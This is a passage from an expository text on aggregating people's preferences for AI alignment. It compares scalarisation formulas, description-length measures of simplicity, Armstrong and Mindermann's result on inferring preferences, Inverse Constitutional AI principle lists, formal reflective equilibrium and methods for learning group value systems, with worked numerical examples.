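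Several other projects found little difference between formulas. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with an exact Pareto search for reducing bias in models trained on the Adult dataset. The two fronts looked similar, although the weighted sum needed more weight settings to cover the front. The exact search guarantees undominated solutions only on the training data, so it can lose that advantage on new data. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) tried four formulas, including a smooth version of Chebyshev, for guiding generative models towards better designs, and all four reached fronts of the same quality.

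*GraphAllocBench* (2026) did find a difference on fronts with deep dents, where smooth Chebyshev gave the most reliable hypervolume. That method needs an ideal point, which isn't known in advance, so it has to estimate the point and update the estimate during training.

A dent can matter only if the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses weighted Chebyshev to improve *harnesses*, the software that surrounds a language model when it acts as an agent. On one coding benchmark, the early Pareto sets contained only two harnesses, and by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives. Chebyshev still guided the search by ruling out changes that improved one objective but made the other worse.

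Weighted sums can also fail during training even when a good solution is achievable. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) shows that a small training step raises an objective only if its reward has a positive covariance with the weighted score across the model's current outputs. Suppose a hard objective has weight 0.2 and variance 1, and an easy one has weight 0.8 and covariance −0.5 with the hard one. The hard objective's covariance with the weighted score is then 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, so the next step makes it worse. With equal weights, the covariance would be 0.25 and the hard objective would improve. These covariances change as the model learns, so an objective can rise early in training and fall later even if the best policies don't require trading one objective off against the other. A developer who sees this should check the covariances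 before concluding that the objectives conflict.

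## Measuring how simple an aggregate is

An aggregate's simplicity depends on the length of its description in a stated language. That length can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two aggregates counts as simpler.

### Why a short description is worth having

A committee can read four principles and object to one of them, but it can't do much with a table of 10,000 scores. A rule also applies to cases nobody has judged yet. If it has many adjustable parts, it can fit every judgment it is based on, including the careless ones, and will then repeat those errors in new cases, which statisticians call *overfitting*. Using fewer adjustable parts reduces this risk because the rule can't fit every mistake.

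The argument from overfitting assumes that there is something beyond the judgments themselves for the rule to get right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what that could be for someone who denies objective moral truths. Such a person could follow their intuition in each case and match their intuitions perfectly. This policy gives no guidance when they have no intuition about a case, but Carlsmith doesn't find this objection decisive, since people can deal with those cases when they arise. He still defends systematic ethics on other grounds.

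An aggregate differs from a person because a program that acts for several people often can't ask them about each new case, so it needs a rule. Even if there are no moral truths, the rule can be right or wrong about what those people would say about the next case if they thought carefully.

A simple aggregate can still be a mistake if the values are complex. If people care about twenty separate things, a rule with three principles must leave most of them out, and whoever applies the rule may sacrifice the omitted things for small gains in the three it covers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites authors from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics who argue that human values are complex in this way.

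### The shortest program

The most general measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. We write it K_L(x) for an object x and a programming language L. By the *invariance theorem*, the choice of language changes the result by at most a constant:

$$|K_L(x)-K_M(x)|\le c_{L,M}\quad\text{for every object } x$$

To see why, suppose we write an interpreter for language M in language L. Any program in M then runs in L if we put the interpreter in front of it, which adds only the interpreter's length.

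The constant in the invariance theorem doesn't depend on the object, so the choice of language hardly matters for very long objects. But many aggregates are short. A ranking of W, X, Y and Z is one of 24, so log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits are enough to identify it, while the interpreter that sets the constant may take thousands of bits. For any ranking, we could even design a language in which that ranking has a one-bit program. The theorem doesn't help us decide which of two short aggregates is simpler.

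No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so in practice we can find only upper limits. Most objects have no short program in a given language. There are about 2⁶¹ rankings of 20 options but fewer than 2⁵⁰ programs shorter than 50 bits, so fewer than one ranking in 2,000 has one that short. The measure also ignores running time, so a one-line rule that would take centuries to apply counts as simple.

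### Rules plus exceptions

A *two-part description* consists of a rule and a list of the cases the rule gets wrong. Its length is the length of the rule plus the length of the list, so a rule shortens the description only if it shortens the list by more than its own length.

Suppose we have 100 pairwise judgments. One rule leaves 12 exceptions, and a set of four rules leaves 2. There are C(100, 12) ways to choose 12 judgments out of 100, so identifying the single rule's exceptions takes log₂ C(100, 12) ≈ 49.9 bits.

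| | One rule | Four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 12 | 2 |
| Bits to name the exceptions | 49.9 | 12.3 |
| Total at 10 bits a rule | 59.9 | **52.3** |
| Total at 20 bits a rule | **69.9** | 92.3 |

We must also state the number of exceptions, but this adds log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The coding language determines which description is shorter, even though the judgments and the exceptions are the same. A rule takes 10 bits if we pick it from an agreed menu of 1,024 rules, and 20 bits if the menu has about a million. The description with four rules is shorter at 10 bits a rule, and the one with a single rule is shorter at 20. They are equally long at about 12.5 bits a rule, which corresponds to a menu of roughly 6,000 rules.

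If we write the rules in English, their length in bits depends on how we encode the text. The phrase "uses bullet points for clarity" has 30 characters, so it takes 240 bits at the usual 8 bits per character. With that encoding, a plain list of the 100 judgments would be shorter than any rule. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that predictable English carries only about one bit per letter, and at that rate the phrase would take about 30 bits.

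More data makes the choice of language matter less. With 1,000 judgments and the same error rates, the single rule would have 120 exceptions and the four rules would have 20. The four rules would then give the shorter total description in any language where each rule takes up to about 129 bits.

A short description of the agents' preferences isn't necessarily a good compromise between them. In the running example, the three agents have 18 pairwise preferences, which take 18 bits to list. The arithmetic mean gives the ranking W, X, Z, Y, which contradicts 5 of them. Stating the ranking, the number of exceptions and which ones they are takes 4.6 + 4.2 + 13.1 = 21.9 bits, more than listing the preferences directly. It takes only about 10.8 bits to say that two agents share one ranking and the third has another. That description is exact, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

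The method also gives every exception in a given set the same penalty, whether the rule gets a trivial judgment wrong or one about somebody's life. A designer who cares about the difference has to weight the exceptions.

### Counting parts

Counting the principles in an aggregate is easier, but the count depends on how we divide them. We can join two principles into one with "and", or add several exceptions to a principle with "unless". Overlapping principles can also make a list longer than it needs to be. *PReMISE* (2026) measures this overlap in rubrics, the written criteria that language models use to judge responses. It compares the number of independent directions in the rubrics' scores with the number of rubrics. If the scores for ten rubrics always rose and fell together, they would have only one independent direction.

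Counting parameters has a similar weakness, because parameters can hold very different amounts of information. The exponent of a power mean is one parameter, but in the running example it matters only whether the exponent falls in the range where W, X or Y wins. Choosing among those ranges takes 1.6 bits, however many decimal places we write. A single number with enough digits could encode a whole table of verdicts, yet it would still count as one parameter and therefore as simple.

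If options have several attributes, we can count how many attributes interact. The table shows how large a description can get with ten yes/no attributes.

| Language | What we have to state | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | a utility for every combination of attributes | 1,024 numbers |
| Additive utility | a weight for each attribute | 10 weights |
| Additive utility with pairs | a weight for each attribute and each pair | 55 weights |
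| Conditional preference network | a preference for each attribute, given at most two others | at most 40 entries |

Each of the compact languages is short because it omits some information about preferences. The diner who matches wine to food, from the section on consistency, needs only three entries in a conditional preference network. An additive utility can't express the diner's wine preferences, because they depend on the food. But the network can't represent how much extra the diner would pay for the right wine, whereas an additive utility can easily represent such amounts for attributes that don't interact. A small network can also be very hard to check for contradictions.

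*Weighted formulas* are more flexible. Each formula that an option satisfies adds its weight to the option's utility. Suppose a family wants a house with at least one of ten features and doesn't care whether it has more. If the language allows "or", one formula with ten terms is enough. If it allows only "and", the family needs a weight for each of the 1,023 non-empty combinations of features, because negative weights have to cancel the extra utility for houses with several features.

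The choice of language can also favour one way of settling conflicts over another. A lexicographic ranking of the houses needs only an ordering of the ten features, which takes about 22 bits. A weighted sum can produce the same ranking, but each weight must exceed the sum of all the smaller ones, so if the weights are whole numbers, the largest must be at least 512.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for decision trees, which check one principle at a time and branch on the answer. Suppose 31 principles each vote for one of two responses. A tree that always follows the majority needs at least 2¹⁵ = 32,768 end points. It can pick a response only after finding 16 votes for it, so each end point covers at most 2¹⁵ of the 2³⁰ voting patterns in which that response wins. If principles may also abstain, a tree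 that follows the highest-priority principle that doesn't abstain needs only 63 end points.

Limiting the size of the tree favours rules in which one principle overrides the others, and makes it harder for several weak reasons to outweigh a strong one. But both kinds of rule are short in a language that has a word for "majority".

### Telling preferences from mistakes

Before we can aggregate preferences, we may have to work them out from what people do. People make mistakes, so their choices don't reveal their preferences directly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't solve this problem by looking for the simplest combination of preferences and mistakes that explains everything a person does.

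An agent can be modelled as a *reward function* R, which scores actions in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills and biases. The agent's *policy* π specifies what it does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

Compatibility alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π. The table shows some compatible pairs, where R and p are the pair we would consider reasonable.

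| Reward function | Planner | What the pair implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R | p | it pursues R, with ordinary human biases |
| zero for everything | always outputs π | it has habits but no preferences |
| 1 for each action in π, 0 for others | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | it wants exactly what it does |
| −1 for each action in π, 0 for others | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | it always does what it least wants |
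| −R | reverses the reward function, then applies p | it wants the opposite of R and gets everything backwards |

The middle three are *degenerate*, meaning they add nothing to a plain record of the agent's behaviour. The argument that simplicity can't exclude them goes as follows.

1. Given any compatible pair, including the simplest, a short program can compute π by applying the planner to the reward function.
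2. Given π, another short program can construct each degenerate pair.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant c longer than the simplest compatible pair.

The reversed pair in the last row differs from the reasonable pair only by two minus signs, so its complexity is also within c of the reasonable pair's. This means we can't even use simplicity to determine whether the agent wants something or its opposite.

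In the running example, suppose C always chooses Y over X, X over Z, and Z over W. If C is rational, it disagrees with A and B about which option is best, and we need the methods from the earlier sections. If C always chooses the opposite of what it prefers, its favourite is W, so all three agents agree on the winner. If C has no preferences, W wins again. All three interpretations predict the same choices, so watching C for longer won't show which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the complete policy.

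The theorem requires a language in which the short programs in the argument really are short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that somebody could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest description. They call the languages they mean "reasonable", but what makes a language reasonable is an open question. In their defence, they argue that operations such as negating a function or searching for the highest score take very little code in ordinary programming languages.

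They also argue, without proving it, that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of the planner would have to specify how a person's biases vary, not just that they exist. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and arguments sometimes change their minds. So the reasonable pair contains information about how we judge rationality that isn't in the behaviour itself.

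This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem, but the conclusion doesn't depend on all of it. Even if the reasonable pair were as simple as the others, simplicity would give no reason to choose it over them.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several other measures:

- **Counting running time as well as length.** The planner that always outputs π runs about as fast as the policy itself, so the pair with no preferences still does well.
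- **Limiting the complexity of only one part.** A reward function of zero is as simple as possible, and so is a planner that just takes the highest immediate reward.
- **Requiring both parts to be about equally complex.** This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but we can combine them by using one in some situations and another in the rest.

They propose adding *normative assumptions* about what kinds of preferences people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about what others want and when others are making mistakes.

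It may also help to look inside the agent. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker against Bob. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. She reaches the same action by different steps in each case. To use those steps as evidence, we have to know what each one represents, which is much harder for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

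Simplicity therefore seems useful, but in a smaller role. If we assume, for example, that people usually prefer what they say they prefer, we can exclude the reversed pair and use simplicity to choose among the remaining explanations. Such assumptions matter as much to the aggregate as the choice of mean, because they can change whether we count someone as an opponent or a supporter of an option.

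### Compressing preference data into principles

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses for which a person has picked the better one. The data record the choices but not the reasons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to summarise the choices as a *constitution*, a short list of principles in English. The best constitution is the one that lets a language model reproduce the most choices, with a limit of n principles. Their method has five steps:

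1. A language model looks at each pair and suggests principles that would explain the choice.
2. An algorithm groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and notes which response it favours or that it doesn't apply.
5. The algorithm discards principles that rarely apply or don't help, and keeps the n with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect choices.

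Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data generated from three known principles. Accuracy rose when they increased the number of principles, n, from 1 to 3 and again from 3 to 5, but improved little after that. Going beyond three probably helped because the method didn't always find all three known principles in three attempts.

They reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between responses, to see whether a constitution could override the model's own preferences. GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the reversed choices with a constitution and 27% without one. When they replaced steps 4 and 5 with a random selection of principles, it reproduced only 41%, so a short list alone wasn't enough.

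With the original choices, an empty constitution was about as accurate as a list of principles, because most of the choices already matched GPT-4o's own preferences. The model acts as the programming language here, and much of the information is in the model instead of the constitution. With the reversed choices, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance using the same constitutions that had helped GPT-4o, so the usefulness of a description depended on the model.

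Two later projects tried to produce better lists. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, noticed that many principles were too specific, such as one favouring responses that engaged with the user's interest in a particular hot sauce. They asked the model for more general principles and chose the most central principle in each group instead of a random one. In a second version, they also grouped similar pairs before generating principles. The table gives the percentage of choices reproduced on new data.

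| Data | Original method | First version | Second version | Unrelated principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 92.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 62.5 |
| Pairs with clearly different ratings | 71.2 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 47.0 |
| Unfiltered human preferences | 60.7 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 56.6 |

The changes helped when the differences between responses were clear, but not on unfiltered preferences, where even the best list scored only about four points higher than principles about unrelated matters, such as preferring cats to dogs.

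*Auto-Rubric* (2025) also generates criteria from individual pairs, but then selects a small set with the highest *coding rate*, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the variety in the set. A near-duplicate adds little to the coding rate, so a short list scores higher when its criteria differ from each other. A simple count of criteria doesn't measure this variety.

**How long the list should be.** Clifford and colleagues tested the original method and a refined one on three sets of human preferences with six language models. The refined method discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones based on cases where they succeeded or failed. When principles decided by majority vote, the refined method's accuracy improved little beyond 20 to 30 principles. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, accuracy fell beyond that point because weaker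 principles began to outvote better ones.

They settled on 30 principles and tried several ways of applying them to new data. These are the average percentages of choices reproduced.

| How the list is applied | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| The most accurate principle that applies | 60.1 | 62.5 |
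| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

The refined principles nearly close the gap between majority vote and a language model's judgment, but many of them are longer. One requires the judge to follow numerical constraints precisely unless doing so introduces errors or leaves out key points. Length is usually measured by the number of principles, which is 30 in both lists, so the measure doesn't capture this difference.

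The selected principles also clearly overfitted the training data. With one model on AlpacaEval, the median principle from the original method applied to only about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%). On average, the selected principles were right 88% of the time on the training cases they covered, but only 59% of the time on new data.

We can use two-part description length to check whether such lists compress the data. Majority vote reproduced about 70% of the training choices. At that accuracy, identifying the exceptions among 800 choices takes about 705 bits, which is 95 fewer than listing every choice. But thirty principles take 300 bits to state, even if each needs only 10. The lists would therefore save bits overall only above about 2,500 choices, or 4,550 at the 65% accuracy they achieved on new data. A code that also used the size of each majority could do better. On datasets of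 this size, though, the lists are better understood as readable summaries that lose much of the detail, and Findeis and colleagues also describe their compression as lossy.

Different lists can be about equally accurate. Clifford and colleagues had two models produce lists from the same preferences in PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many backgrounds. One list emphasised personal relationships and understanding the user's concerns, and the other favoured inviting further discussion and giving practical advice. The lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the choices in new data.

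The same list of principles can also produce different results depending on how it is applied. With the original principles, a language model and majority vote chose the same response in 73.4% of cases, compared with 78.4% after refinement. Models also interpret individual principles differently. When two models both classed one of the original principles as applicable, their answers about which response it favoured matched 72.2% of the time. A single model's answers matched its own earlier ones 80.5% of the time, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. Refinement raised agreement between models only to 73.0%.

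An accurate list therefore doesn't show why people made their choices, but it can still reveal a problem in the data. Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favouring overly long responses applied to 97% of the pairs they tested in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and matched people's choices in about 57% of those pairs. These people may not have intended to reward length, but a model trained on their choices could still learn to do so.

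## Trading fidelity against coherence and simplicity

An aggregate that keeps nearly everything people said will often keep their contradictions too, and it may take pages to describe. Making it consistent or short usually means overriding somebody's preferences. We therefore have to combine fidelity, coherence and simplicity. As in the earlier sections, this means choosing a scale, weights and an exponent, and deciding whether one criterion should have absolute priority.

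Suppose there are three candidate aggregates. K is a long list of rules that satisfies almost every stated preference, M is a short, consistent code that departs from half of them, and L lies in between. The means in the table give fidelity a weight of 0.6, and coherence and simplicity 0.2 each.

| Candidate | Fidelity | Coherence | Simplicity | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
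| K | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | **0.73** | 0.63 |
| L | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | **0.69** |
| M | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

K ranks first under the arithmetic mean and L under the geometric mean. With these weights, K ranks first when the exponent of the power mean is above about 0.60, and L ranks first at every finite exponent below that. If coherence comes first and the other standards only break ties, M ranks first. All three candidates are in the Pareto set, so none of them dominates another.

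L is an unsupported option, like X in the running example. In a weighted sum, L beats M only if the fidelity weight is at least the coherence weight plus 1.6 times the simplicity weight. It beats K only if the fidelity weight is at most 0.75 times the coherence weight plus 1.5 times the simplicity weight. No weights meet both conditions, so a committee that agrees to use a weighted sum has already ruled out L. If coherence and simplicity have equal weights, the choice jumps from M to K as the fidelity weight passes 0.55.

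### Criteria as voters

These calculations assume that 0.1 of fidelity is comparable with 0.1 of simplicity, which is hard to justify. We could instead use only each criterion's ranking of the candidates, but then Arrow's theorem becomes a problem.

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in 1977 that the criteria for a good scientific theory, such as accuracy and simplicity, can conflict, and that there are many acceptable algorithms for weighing them but no way to single one out as correct. In 2011 Samir Okasha argued that there is no acceptable algorithm, because Arrow's theorem applies with criteria in place of voters. With three or more theories and at least two criteria, no rule for ranking the theories can meet all of Arrow's conditions.

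In our example, fidelity ranks the candidates K, L, M, while coherence and simplicity both rank them M, L, K. If each criterion has one vote, M beats both K and L by two votes to one. If fidelity has 60% of the vote, K wins, because fidelity outvotes the other two criteria combined and becomes a dictator. L comes second on every criterion, but the rankings don't show whether it is a good compromise or barely better than the worst candidate.

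Okasha suggested escaping Arrow's impossibility theorem as Sen did, by using cardinal scores that we can compare across criteria. We must then justify how much of one criterion to give up for another. Two-part description length is one attempt, since it measures both the rule and its exceptions in bits, but the trade-off still depends on the coding language.

Michael Morreau replied that the theorem's requirement that a rule handle every possible combination of rankings is too strong, because a theory's simplicity, unlike a voter's preferences, doesn't vary from one occasion to the next. If we fix the logic and the coding language, coherence and simplicity always rank our candidates M, L, K, and only fidelity can vary. The rule "put M first, and rank K and L by fidelity" then always gives a complete ranking, respects unanimity, and compares each pair separately. No criterion is a dictator,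 because M stays first even when fidelity ranks it last, and K beats L whenever fidelity favours K, even though coherence and simplicity both favour L.

So Arrow's conditions can all hold on this restricted domain. But the rule is bad because it would put M first even if M contradicted everything anyone had said. Restricting the domain means Arrow's proof that no rule can meet the conditions no longer applies, but it doesn't provide a good rule. The restriction also depends on a fixed coding language, since changing the language could alter the simplicity ranking.

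### Reflective equilibrium as a weighted sum

Philosophers have long traded these standards off informally. In *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, we look for principles that fit our judgments, revise the judgments that don't fit, and continue until neither needs to change. Critics have complained that this is too vague to guide anyone. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) responds with a model of the method that a computer can run.

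The model represents a topic by N sentences and their negations, with fixed logical relations between them. An agent has *commitments* C, which are the sentences the agent accepts, and a *theory* T, which is a set of principles. The theory must be consistent. The commitments may contain hidden contradictions, but never both a sentence and its negation. The agent tries to maximise a weighted sum of three scores:

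$$Z=\alpha_A A+\alpha_S S+\alpha_F F$$

$$A=1-\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^2,\qquad S=1-\left(\frac{|T|-1}{|\overline{T}|}\right)^2,\qquad F=1-\left(\frac{D_0}{N}\right)^2$$

- *Account*, A, measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. D adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that the agent hasn't accepted.
- *Systematicity*, S, is a measure of simplicity. |T| is the number of principles, and |T̄| is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
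- *Faithfulness*, F, measures fidelity to the agent's initial commitments. D₀ adds 1 for each one that the agent has dropped or now denies, and nothing for new commitments.

In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10. The agent finds the theory with the highest Z given its commitments, then the commitments with the highest Z given that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes anything. The process always ends because Z never falls and there are finitely many states, but it can end below the highest possible Z because each step revises only the theory or only the commitments.

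One example has seven sentences. Sentence s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and the negation of s₆, while s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and the negation of s₄. The agent starts with s₃ to s₇. These are the steps, with the value of Z that the formulas give after each.

| Step | What the agent does | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | adopts s₂ and s₃ as principles | 0.9705 |
| 2 | denies s₄ and accepts whatever else the theory entails | 0.9867 |
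| 3 | removes s₃ from the principles | 0.9908 |
| 4 | drops s₃ as a commitment | 0.9918 |

The agent adopts s₃ as a principle and removes it two steps later because the distance D is squared, so the same increase in D adds less to D² when D is small. At step 1, leaving s₃ out would raise D from 1.6 to 2.6, which would add 4.2 to D². At step 3, leaving it out raises D from 0 to 1, which adds only 1.

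The agent ends with a single principle, s₂, that entails exactly the sentences it accepts. Because Z is also as high as possible, this is what Beisbart and colleagues call a *full* reflective equilibrium. But the agent has given up two of its five initial commitments, and a process that settled on s₁ would have scored equally well. A random choice at step 1 determines whether the agent ends up accepting or denying s₄.

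The outcome is also sensitive to the weights. The agent takes step 3 only if systematicity has more weight than account, and step 4 only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. If we raise the weight of faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.12 and lower that of systematicity to 0.53, the agent keeps s₃ as a commitment that its theory doesn't explain.

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 processes with random initial commitments on these seven sentences. The process reached the highest possible Z in 95% of runs, and 75% of those results were full equilibria, so about 71% of all runs ended in a full equilibrium. In another 500 runs, with the original examples but random weights, the figures were 88% and 65%, so about 57% ended in a full equilibrium.

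In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) simulated four versions of the model over a much wider range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about which version performs best, because the results depended too heavily on the weights and the number of sentences.

Versions that don't square the distances have a particularly sharp boundary where account and faithfulness have equal weight. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to their report, proves that if account has more weight, every state with the highest Z is a full equilibrium. If faithfulness has more weight, the commitments in every such state are as faithful as possible to the initial ones. This is because an initial commitment that the theory doesn't entail lowers Z by α_A/N if the agent keeps it and by α_F/N if the agent drops it. Keeping it therefore gives a higher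 Z when α_A is smaller, and dropping it does when α_F is smaller.

The measure of simplicity is also flawed because it gives any theory with one principle the maximum systematicity of 1, whether the theory entails six sentences or only itself. An agent can therefore score well by accepting a single sentence and adopting it as its whole theory. According to *Trivial Endpoints*, another appendix, such states make up 0.9% of the optimal states in the original version and 8.1% in the corresponding version without squares.

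The model describes one agent, and we can't just pool several people's preferences as its initial commitments. A holds that W is better than X and C holds the opposite, but the model doesn't allow a sentence and its negation together. We could let each person run the process separately and hope that they converge. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) reports simulations in which the process increased agreement but didn't lead to a unique result. The process is therefore useful before aggregation, but another method has to resolve the remaining disagreement.

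### Attributing values to a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, which the first section mentioned, trades off similar criteria at an earlier stage, when we are still working out what each person values. It starts from a causal model of a brain and asks which beliefs, preferences and decision procedure to attribute to it. Four criteria guide the attribution:

- *Compression*: the attribution should give a short description of how the brain works.
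- *Coherence*: the attributed states should fit together.
- *Instrumental rationality*: the brain's decisions should serve the preferences we attribute to it.
- *Ambition*: the attribution should credit the brain with substantial aims.

Ambition matters because a brain that wants nothing is easy to describe, never contradicts itself, and can't fail to serve its preferences. Instrumental rationality counts against the previous section's reversed interpretation, in which a person wants the opposite of what they pursue. These criteria are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary. They can also conflict. A description that includes someone's inconsistencies may fit their brain better but score worse on coherence, so the preferences we attribute to them depend on how we weigh the criteria.

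Ku revises the attributed preferences using people's higher-order criteria for deciding what to value and how to decide. A person's *rational* utility function is the one their brain would arrive at by better satisfying those criteria, without unrelated distortions of value. Because brains are messy, Ku proposes to simulate many ways a brain might develop and aggregate the results, using a measure called *agential identity* to check that the simulated person is still the same person. A social welfare function then merges different people's rational utility functions.

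A reader of Ku's summary asked how anyone could tell a distortion from a value, since what one person considers a bias another may consider a taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in someone's values that their higher-order criteria don't govern, such as a change due to noise or mere association. The result then depends on identifying those criteria correctly. If the first stage mistakes a prejudice for a higher-order criterion, the later stages will preserve it. Ku answers that we can assess a criterion only by the person's other criteria, and suspects that the whole process amounts to some form of reflective equilibrium, which would still leave the problem of setting the weights.

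The same reader suggested that distortions may be what makes each person unique. Ku doesn't expect all agents to share the same norms, and notes that even a shared norm can preserve individuality if it accounts for a person's current state.

Another objection is that the social welfare function ranked outcomes without giving them cardinal utilities, so it doesn't determine whether the group should take a middling outcome or an even chance of the best and the worst. Ku accepted this and planned to use people's preferences over lotteries instead.

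The remaining objection was that the compromise depends on distances between rankings, which change when we describe the outcomes differently. Kemeny's rule, for example, picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. Condorcet's three voters rank the outcomes x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Each of these rankings has a total distance of 4, so the rule can't choose between them. Now suppose we list x as two outcomes that every voter considers equally good. Each comparison with x then counts twice, and the totals become 7, 7 and 6, so z comes first although nobody's preferences have changed. Ku's initial version assumed that the list of outcomes was given. Anyone building such a system would have to justify that list as carefully as the welfare function.

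### One value system or several

Ku's social welfare function merges everyone's preferences into a single ranking. Dividing people into groups and giving each group its own aggregate can often increase fidelity, but each group makes the description longer. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) look for a balance between a single ranking and many groups in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*.

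They model a group's *value system* as a weighted sum of scores on several values. *Representativeness* is the average share of each person's choices that their group's value system reproduces, so it measures fidelity. *Conciseness* is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups' value systems disagree. Despite the name, it doesn't measure the length of a description. It discourages near-duplicate groups, but ten very different groups could score higher than two similar ones. The method tries to maximise an adapted *Dunn index*:

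$$\frac{\text{conciseness}}{1-\text{representativeness}}$$

The data came from 388 people in Switzerland who each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. The algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the group that fits them best and adjusting the groups' weights. It also makes random changes to avoid getting stuck, and prioritises measures of the three values that agree with those values' definitions.

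These are the average results for three groups.

| Group | People | Main weights | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | comfort 0.92 | 0.865 |
| Time | 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 0.797 |
| Cost | 38 | cost 0.89 | 0.816 |

Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the whole sample. The algorithm had no information about trip purpose, so this is some evidence that the groups reflect real differences.

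Representativeness was 0.807 with a single value system for everyone, 0.815 with two groups and 0.845 with three. The Dunn index was highest for two groups, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three because the improvement in representativeness was more noticeable. They therefore made the final trade-off by judgment rather than by formula, though three may well be the better choice. Conciseness did not limit the number of groups either, since the algorithm always used the maximum allowed.

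The single value system is simple to describe, with 99% of its weight on comfort, but that weight may overstate how much people cared about comfort. One route counted as more comfortable than another only if it had both fewer changes and shorter intervals between trains. In the other cases, about 28%, the algorithm could assign any comfort ratings, and it may have assigned ones that fit choices people made for other reasons.

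Additional tests measured how much keeping the values readable reduces fidelity. When the researchers fitted a single reward function without requiring it to respect the definitions of time, cost and comfort, representativeness rose to 0.964, but the function's components matched those definitions only about half the time or less. When they fixed the measures of the three values first and fitted the weights afterwards, representativeness fell to 0.750.

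In Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, the method also learns a policy for each group and asks people for new comparisons as it goes. The trade-off is different too. It now minimises

$$\frac{1-\text{representativeness}}{1+\text{conciseness}}$$

This formula gives representativeness more influence and still distinguishes between solutions when conciseness is zero. For the train data, replacing the old formula with this one would change the highest-scoring solution from two groups to three if the two-group solution had a conciseness between about 0.51 and 0.70.

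The choice of formula does matter in one of the 2026 tests, which simulated firefighters with five different value systems. The 2025 method had an average representativeness of 0.915 and a conciseness of 0.163, while the new method had 0.968 and 0.049. On these averages, the 2025 method scores better under the old formula (1.92 to 1.53), but the new method scores better under the new one (0.031 to 0.073, where lower is better).

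Outside evidence supports the new formula. The 2025 method's policies were so poor that their hypervolume was zero, while the new method's reached 38.8, compared with 40.5 for policies trained on the true rewards. The new method found four or five groups, close to the true number. In a driving simulation with 14 value systems, it found only four to six, though its representativeness was still 0.908. The simulated people followed weighted sums exactly, as the method assumes, but real people may not.

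### Checking how robust a choice is

We rarely have outside evidence about which trade-off is right, but we can test how much the choice depends on decisions that could reasonably have been made differently. For K, L and M, a check might go as follows.

1. Choose a baseline and record the winner. We'll use the geometric mean with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which selects L.
2. Vary the weights and record where the winner changes.
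3. Return to the original weights and vary the exponent.
4. Return to the baseline and change the logic. This means scoring every candidate's coherence again, since a weaker logic may excuse contradictions in several of them.
5. Return to the baseline, describe every candidate in another plausible coding language, and score simplicity again.

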